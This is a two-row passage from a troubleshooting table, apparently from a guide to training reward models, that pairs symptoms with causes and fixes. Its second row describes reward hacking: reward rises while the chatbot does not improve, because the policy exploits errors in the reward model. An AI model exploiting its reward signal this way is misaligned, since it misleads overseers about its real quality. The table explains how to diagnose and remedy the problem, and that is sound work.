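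| The model repeats labels that experts reject | Errors that annotators share | New labels for that kind of comparison, or Factor-BT for a known bias |
| Reward rises but the chatbot gets no better | Exploited errors in the reward model | New labels on the chatbot's current responses, a stronger penalty on drift |
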